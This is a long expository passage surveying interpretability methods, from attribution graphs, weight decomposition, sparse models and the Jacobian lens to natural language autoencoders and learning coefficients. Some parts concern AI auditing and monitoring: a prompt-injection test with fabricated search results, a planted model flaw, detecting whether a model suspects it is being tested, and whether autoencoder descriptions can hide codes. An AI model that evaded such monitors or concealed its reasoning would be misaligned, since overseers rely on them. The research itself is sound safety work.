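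A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive display. In their experience, a trained user could spot the key mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but needed more time to check it. Researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

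### How Claude ends a rhyme

The best-known finding from attribution graphs concerns poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise until the last word and only then pick one that rhymed and made sense.

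The graph instead showed that at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the earlier word "like", through features for comparisons, so the model appeared to be building a line that could end in "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, the line tended to end with "green". Making the same change at any other token had no effect. They also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

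The 70% figure shows that such features can control the ending, but a strong enough intervention might do that even if the model did not normally plan. Suppressing a feature the model had activated by itself also changed the line, which is better evidence of planning. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder lacks features for the other words, or the model does not always plan.

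They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of the mechanism. The published cases therefore show what the method can find, but not how often it succeeds on questions other people choose.

Other graphs mostly added detail to known results. For 36 + 59, one path in the model estimates the sum at around 92, while another computes its last digit, 5. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already found that language models do arithmetic with many rough rules, and the graph showed how such rules combine to give 95.

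### Where the graphs fall short

Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, they cannot explain why a head attends to a particular token. For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the graph shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It misses the induction head, which older methods had found, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that this might be a regression. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Harish Kamath and colleagues that partly explains attention patterns, though the resulting circuits are seldom simple. In spring 2026, Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention among its new tools.

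The transcoder may also reach the right answer through different steps from the model's. In one comparison, the average path through a graph had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Ameisen and colleagues count shorter paths as an advantage because they are easier to read, but warn that they may not match the model's own steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from 2026, shows such a mismatch in a small logical model with a known mechanism. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which the usual sparsity penalty encouraged.

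Labels are another source of error. Larger dictionaries tend to split one general feature into many specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to mean "green" and were active on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the codes programmers use for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

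They then asked a language model to pick out the influential feature from each of ten groups of three to five lookalikes. A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random one averages 0.5. With only the passages that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding a list of the later features that each one affects improved the score to 0.381. The sample is small, but the result casts doubt on the common practice of naming features by reading their top passages.

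### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition takes apart the weights instead of the activations. Training changes the weights, so the method's developers expect to find the mechanisms there. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for the pieces. They should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy models, including the model of superposition described above.

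It was too expensive for larger networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how a second version made it more practical by using simpler pieces and training a function to predict which ones matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a third version to a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each matrix of weights as a sum:

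W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of direction v is in the incoming activation and adds that amount of direction u to the output. A separate network estimates which pieces are necessary for each token. During training, an adversary removes the supposedly unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly, in whatever combination does the most damage. Without this test, two pieces that cancel each other out might both look unnecessary, because removing them together changes nothing. The method could also create a separate piece for every training example and reproduce the right outputs without describing the network.

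The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 were necessary for an average token. Giving the method more pieces did not make it use more, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features. But when limited to the necessary pieces, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found that one pair of pieces, spread across several heads, produced most of the attention to recent tokens. A single head was therefore the wrong unit for this behaviour, which researchers had long described in terms of "previous-token heads", like the one that induction heads rely on.

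In another example, six pieces were enough to make the model predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". But when an adversary could choose which of the remaining pieces to restore, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six-piece circuit left out most of what prevents the model from giving other answers. A fuller circuit for this sentence had 150 pieces. For the matching sentence about a prince, a 160-piece circuit kept the probability of "his" at 0.38 under attack, compared with 0.51 in the original model.

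Even the full decomposition, which held up moderately well against an adversary given 20 rounds of adjustment, failed when the adversary had 160. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with "o", a task they had chosen because the relevant pieces were unusually clear. A conventional method trained on 947 examples caused fewer side effects than the hand edit.

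Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large piece. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on other text. Because someone has to choose the inputs first, this version is less likely to reveal something nobody thought to look for.

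### Models built to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the tool, training transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

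One task is to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The full circuit for this task has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

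In another task, the model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages these detections over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that this should fail for long lists. Two brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, but two in 200 tokens average only 0.01, which may be too weak to count as a nested list. Both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on long nested lists. This is strong evidence of understanding, because the explanation predicted a mistake on new inputs and in models outside the original study.

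Each of these circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect to build leading models this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two models' activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's answer too, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

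*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial share of those remaining in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Readable models can suggest mechanisms to look for in other models, but the bracket example is still one of the few cases in which researchers have checked that a mechanism carries over.

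### Which came first

The discoveries can be sorted by whether a new tool revealed something unexpected or an idea told researchers what to look for.

| Discovery | What came first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for fine detail beside smooth areas | Tool | Pictures of neurons revealed them without a prior hypothesis |
| Superposition | Tool | Pictures showed car information in dog neurons, and the explanation followed |
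| Othello squares stored as "mine" or "yours" | Idea | An existing type of probe worked once the question changed |
| Backup attention heads | Tool | They appeared when researchers disabled the main heads |
| Induction heads | Idea | Algebra showed how two layers could work together |
| Millions of readable features in Claude | Mixed | Superposition suggested the method, but not which features it would find |
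| Rhyme planning | Tool | The researchers had expected improvisation |
| Previous-token behaviour spread over several heads | Mixed | Earlier work had named the behaviour, and decomposition changed its location |
| Failure on long nested lists | Mixed | Sparse training exposed the circuit, and reasoning about it predicted the failure |

Some of these labels are debatable. Elhage and colleagues also examined attention patterns when they found induction heads, and the tool that revealed rhyme planning had a design that depended on the idea of superposition. That idea came from pictures of neurons, so it is hard to credit the whole sequence to tools alone or ideas alone.

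The tool-first cases still support part of Wentworth's argument, because they include findings that researchers say they did not expect. But the researchers are mostly reporting their surprise from memory. Lindsey and colleagues believe they found mechanisms with their graphs that they would not have guessed. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, because they did not record their predictions in advance or make a blinded comparison. Writing down a guess before opening each graph would take a few minutes and would make the next list of unexpected findings much more informative.

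## Case records: turning internal states into words

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs give researchers numbered features, and someone still has to work out what each one means and label it. The labels can be wrong, as with the two "green" features in Claude. Other tools skip this step because they output words directly, as a ranked list, an answer to a question or a paragraph.

### The logit lens

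A language model scores every token by multiplying the residual stream after the last layer by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the residual stream in earlier layers of GPT-2. The top-scoring tokens often looked like guesses at the next word that improved from layer to layer. Researchers call this method the logit lens because the scores are called logits.

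The logit lens assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the activation, but it can be badly wrong in earlier layers. Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "euro" and (0, 1) for "France". For the activation (3, 1) in a middle layer, the logit lens gives "euro" a score of 3 and "France" a score of 1. But if the remaining layers usually turn (x, y) into (0.1x + 0.6y, 0.9x + 0.2y), the activation becomes (0.9, 2.9) by the last layer, which makes the model more likely to say "France".

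### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measures how language models turn internal states into words. Anthropic published the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in July 2026.

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. If a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to it, the final-layer stream at the same or a later position t′ changes by approximately

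(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry is the change in one of the final numbers per unit change in one of the earlier numbers.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general tendency to say a word with that prompt's particular use for it. When a prompt asks for a capital, strengthening "France" makes "Paris" more likely, and when it asks for a currency, "euro". Imagine four prompts on which a nudge towards "France" always raises the score for "France" by 1, while "Paris", "euro", "wine" and "Europe" each rise by 2 on one prompt only. On every single prompt a related word comes first. In the averages, "France" leads with 1 and the others have 0.5 each. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text and over pairs of positions within them:

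J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would give the logit lens. A researcher computes J_ℓ once for each layer and can then read any activation from that layer with a single matrix multiplication.

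*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains replies from several outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to respond. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why it helps to include later positions. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" immediately, before it is clear whether the text will mention sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well appear later. In the quantitative comparisons, versions of the J-lens that used only one output position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

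An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions with a hidden intermediate step, it tends to skip that step and show the answer. Nanda's explanation is that a trained matrix picks up whatever usually accompanies an activation, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off further computation.

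### A reading, step by step

One of the test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens list for the relevant positions includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, J-lens lists generally switch to the token the model is about to write.

To test whether the model uses "spider" to find the answer, Gurnee and colleagues take the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", put them in the columns of a matrix V, and calculate how much of each the activation h contains:

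c = V†h

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for the directions not being at right angles. If c is (5, 1), they exchange the amounts to get (1, 5) and leave everything else in the activation alone:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

After this change at every position, the model's top answer becomes "6".

The lists can also show the intermediate steps of a calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through Claude Opus 4.5's layers, 42 about 8% further on, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

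### The global workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues interpret such results using global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all access. The workspace holds little information at a time, and routine processing goes on without it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experiences.

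Their candidate for the workspace is the J-space, the set of all activations that are a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. They built the lens to find information that a model can report, then tested whether the same information had four other properties that the theory links to conscious access.

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report it | Ask the model to think of a sport, and swap "soccer" for "rugby" before it answers | It names rugby |
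| The model can hold it on request | Ask it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" tops the list halfway through the sentence |
| It takes part in reasoning | Swap the hidden step in 50 two-step questions | The answer follows the swap in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5 |
| Many processes can use it | Make the same swap, such as "France" for "China", under different questions | The answer follows in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
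| Routine processing does not need it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | It names French as the language but continues the passage in Spanish |

The swaps that failed were mostly of concepts that the lens had barely detected beforehand, and number words did worst.

To test whether swapping "spider" works only because its direction already contains some of "8", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it works out the number of legs.

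They also tested whether any representation of the hidden step would have worked as well. They built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept, and split each vector into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part made up only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is the best evidence that the lens finds something the model uses, because the concept vectors came from a separate method.

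Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position left the model about as good at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the removal covered a wide band of layers. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in its activations.

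The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. A J-lens list therefore describes only a small part of the model's state, though that part seems to matter a great deal for reasoning.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, so readers have to combine the words themselves. Auditors once gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model ignored them without explanation. The J-lens lists at that point included "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". A reader who knows that a prompt injection is text planted to hijack a model can infer that Opus may have suspected one. Nanda, an interpretability specialist, writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading of the transcript.

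The lists also don't show whether "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong to one thought or to three. At some positions the top words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain something that the averaged Jacobian fails to read. A model might also carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space, just as it continues a Spanish passage without needing the word "Spanish".

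The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the modern form of global workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark, but they list several differences from the brain:

- Entry into the human workspace is sudden and all-or-none, an effect they call ignition, and the first draft of the study had not shown this.
- The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four.
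- The brain probably has dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else.
- Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, but information in a transformer moves through the layers in one direction only.

Gurnee and colleagues ran more experiments in response. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through, the activations settled close to one country or the other. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were detectable at any time, with one or two in a single layer. These results weaken the objections about ignition and capacity. Dehaene and Naccache themselves suggest that successive layers might do similar work to the missing loops, and that a model also reads back its own output.

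In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious, accept that models have a privileged set of representations. They are less sure that these form a unified workspace. The lens selects directions with large effects on what the model says, so their influence on many parts of the network may not be surprising. The set might still be a collection of separate mechanisms.

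Whether the readings hold up in other models matters more for interpretability than the name. Nanda's group reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens built from only 25 short prompts. Nanda expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but much worse at confirming them, with many false positives.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and answers a question about it, which a list of words cannot do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers train these oracles. For example, an instruction at the start of a conversation might tell an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics. The researchers save an activation from the conversation, insert it into the oracle's prompt in place of a token,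 and ask how the assistant engages the user. They know the answer from the instruction, so they can train the oracle to give it. They hope the oracle will also answer correctly when nobody knows the answer.

That hope is hard to check. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess the answer from a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?", whereas a tool that mentions Russian unprompted has no such hint.

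### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need labelled answers because they use the activation itself as the answer key. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published NLAs in May 2026, and Chalnev developed a closely related method at about the same time.

An NLA consists of two copies of the language model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one where h came from, reads the description and produces a vector AR(z). Training tries to make this vector as close as possible to the original:

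loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

To compare models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert the loss into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training from scratch does not work, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 the beginning of a text and ask it to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the FVE is about 0.3–0.4.

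The lists are another model's guesses about what the model under study might be tracking, and the researchers admit that their request "leads the witness". Finished NLAs still produce text in the style of the lists, so a plausible tone isn't evidence that the content is right.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. Ordinary training requires calculating how a slight change in the verbalizer's weights affects the loss, which isn't possible here because the verbalizer chooses whole words, and a word can't change slightly. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely and the others less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. The FVE rises to 0.6–0.8, and each tenfold increase in training steps adds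 roughly the same amount.

The descriptions also became more useful during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in five settings with known answers, and scores rose for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task. Any language model that saw the original text would do well on these tasks, so the results don't show that NLAs reveal anything hard to find.

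Editing a description provides a more direct test. For the poem in which a hungry man grabs a carrot, an NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled up the difference between the two vectors, and added it to the original activation. Opus 4.6 then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

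### How much a paragraph can carry

An FVE of 0.75 may sound too high for a paragraph of English. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions, gives a rough idea of what it requires. To describe a number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ², so that the average squared error is D, one needs at least

R = ½ log₂(σ² / D) bits

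Explaining 75% of the variance leaves D = σ²/4, so R = ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. An activation made up of independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance would therefore need at least one bit per dimension. Reaching the warm start's FVE of about 0.35 would take only 0.31 bits per dimension.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a published NLA, has a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, so this simple calculation gives 3,584 bits. The NLAs' descriptions are under 500 tokens long. At the maximum of 17 bits per token, 500 tokens could carry 8,500 bits, but at the typical rate for English, about 4 bits per token, they carry only about 2,000. If activations consisted of independent numbers, plain English of this length could not reach an FVE of 0.75, and the text would have to be a dense code to do so.

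Real activations take fewer bits to describe because their dimensions are correlated. Suppose two numbers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their variance is 1.9 along one diagonal direction and 0.1 across it. The encoding that explains 75% of the total variance in the fewest bits ignores the smaller direction and describes the larger one with a squared error of 0.4. This takes ½ log₂(1.9/0.4), or 1.12 bits for the pair, instead of the 2 bits needed if the numbers were uncorrelated. With thousands of correlated dimensions the reduction can be much larger, so a high FVE does not by itself suggest a hidden code.

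A description with a high FVE can still leave out what matters, because the measure gives the most weight to whatever varies most. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations, yet much of the model's multi-step reasoning depends on it. A description could explain 75% of the variance and omit the J-space entirely.

### Hidden codes and confabulation

The two halves of an NLA train together, so they could develop a private language in which "rabbit" means something else. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To look for subtler codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points reduced the FVE only slightly, and that reduction did not grow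 during training. Summarizing them reduced the FVE much more, but summarizing also removes information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Confabulation is a worse problem. To study it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of activations from ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims it could check against those texts. Haiku sometimes made mistakes.

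Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The overall rate of false claims, which the researchers call substantial, stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions got better at rebuilding activations.

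Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLAs for themes and repeated statements, and confirm anything important by other means. Used this way, NLAs have helped an automated auditor find a planted flaw in a model and helped Anthropic examine models before release. Auditors care most about claims they can't check against the text, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, so an error rate measured on claims about the text may not apply to them.

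### Does reconstruction show that a description is true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training objective does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The dispute that followed is about how much evidence a successful reconstruction still provides.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), from July, proposes checking one claim at a time. It measures the quality of a reconstruction ĥ as

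r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and the floor is the value expected by chance. A researcher then flips one claim in the description and sees how far r falls. With a floor of 0.30, for example, a cosine of 0.930 gives r = 0.90. If flipping "the user is angry" to "the user is calm" lowers the cosine to 0.923, r falls by only 0.01, and the good score was never evidence that the user was angry. A large fall isn't proof either, because the reconstruction may depend on a phrase whose content is false.

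Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to pick out the right activation, and that a false description can do that. Similarly, in an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, "the man drinking a martini" can pick out a party guest whose glass contains only water. Šekrst and Geld compare NLAs to people's explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists have found can differ from the actual causes.

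The main experiment is in Denamganaï (2026), *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October. Denamganaï took descriptions that the published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had written for 40 conversations and tested each against false alternatives. The NLA's own reconstructor turned every description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closest to the true activation won. This test favours the NLA, since a human monitor never sees the true activation.

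| Alternative description | Comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| One written for a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The original with one claim made false | 60.2% (95% interval: 47.1% to 72.8%) |
| The original with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9%, depending on the method |

The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. In one conversation, the false version changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". Changes like this increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

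Geometry explains most of this. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees, so the score barely changes.

In a separate test, the reconstructor matched a description to the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases, which provides about 4.8 of the 5.3 bits needed to identify it. By comparison, a test that distinguishes a true claim from a false one 60.2% of the time provides about 0.03 bits per claim.

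Denamganaï also considered whether the reconstructor had failed to understand text by an outside author. When another model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning, the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards that of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%. A private language therefore can't explain the result. However, 5% of the rewrites seriously damaged the reconstruction, and nothing in their wording showed which ones would.

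Only 35 conversations contributed to the 60.2% figure, and its interval includes chance. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original descriptions are true, although NLAs are known to confabulate. If "trademark" is wrong in the original, both claims are false, and the original should win about half the time. The reconstructor may therefore be better at recognising true claims than the figure suggests. All the false claims concern the conversation, which a monitor could simply read. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, because nobody has an independent record of them.

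The results are compatible with the evidence from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Their "mouse" experiment succeeded because it enlarged the difference between two reconstructions before adding it to the model. A small edit can therefore move a reconstruction in a meaningful direction, even when the movement is too small to change the score. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models.

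The proposed repairs follow from these findings. Denamganaï wants researchers to evaluate NLAs against false alternatives that are equally specific, and to add such comparisons to the training. If S is the score of a description, the extra loss could take the form

max(0, γ − S(true) + highest S(false))

which falls to zero only when the true description beats every false one by a margin γ. Someone has to know which description is true, so this is easiest for claims about the conversation and hardest for claims about a model's intentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead proposes "decodability supervision", which trains the model under study so that its activations are easier to decode. The cost is any loss of skill at predicting text, and auditors could use the method only on models that they are allowed to retrain.

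*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests whether NLAs reveal facts that a model can't or won't state when asked. Its baseline NLA reads activations from layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B. One test uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages. A writer's native language affects their word choice, so knowing it helps a model predict the next word, but training probably discourages an assistant from commenting on it. The researchers know each writer's native language, and random guesses would be right only about 11% of the time. A correct description shows that the activation contains clues to the writer's native language, but the verbalizer, like any powerful probe, may have inferred the language from those clues itself.

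## Case records: instruments built from a theory of learning

Researchers could try sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which read a network's activations, without a mathematical theory of how networks learn. Other instruments measure how the training data shaped the weights. Their designs are based on theorems, so they are good cases for examining whether theory has to come before tools.

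### The loss landscape

Every setting of a network's weights has a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. The losses form a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as its height. Training moves the weights downhill and stops somewhere low.

Classical statistics assumes that the lowest point of the loss is the bottom of a bowl, curving upwards in every direction. Neural networks break this assumption. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, u + v. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the best settings form a line along a valley floor. Statisticians call such models singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe how they learn.

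The theory is about Bayesian learning, which doesn't pick one setting of the weights. It spreads probability over all of them, in a distribution called the posterior, and gives more to those that fit the data. With n training examples, the probability of a region of the landscape depends on its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the solution there. Regions with lower F get more probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. Bayesian learning favours the simple solution until there are about 43,000 examples, when the complicated solution's lower loss begins to outweigh its extra complexity.

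### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted λ to a single trained network. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly the volume of good settings near the trained weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's, then, leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

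V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Lau and colleagues compare two loss landscapes that have the same parameter count, two weights each, but different values of λ. The loss w₁² + w₂² forms a round bowl and has a λ of 1, while w₁²w₂⁴ has long flat valleys and a λ of ¼. Making the permitted error ε sixteen times smaller shrinks the area of good settings by a factor of sixteen in the bowl but only two in the valleys. Halving ε therefore requires one more bit of precision about the weights in the bowl, and only a quarter of a bit in the valleys.

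Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling settings near the trained weights w*:

1. Start at w* and take a small batch of data.
2. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.
3. Pull them slightly back towards w* and add random noise.
4. Repeat many times, recording the loss.
5. Calculate λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average recorded loss − loss at w*).

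This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The noise pushes the weights in every direction, but only movement up the valley walls raises the loss. With a million examples and an average rise in loss of 0.001, the estimate is about 72.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for these networks' true learning coefficients, and the estimates matched it in networks with up to 100 million weights. True values are available for few other models, although *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers those with two parameters. For an image classifier, Lau and colleagues could only compare estimates with each other. Training with larger steps or smaller batches produced a lower LLC and better accuracy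 on new images, a difference the training loss did not show because it fell to zero in most runs.

### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how a material responds to a small disturbance, for example how much a weak magnetic field changes its magnetisation. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the idea to language models. The disturbance is a slight increase in one kind of text in the training data, and the response is a change in one component, such as an attention head.

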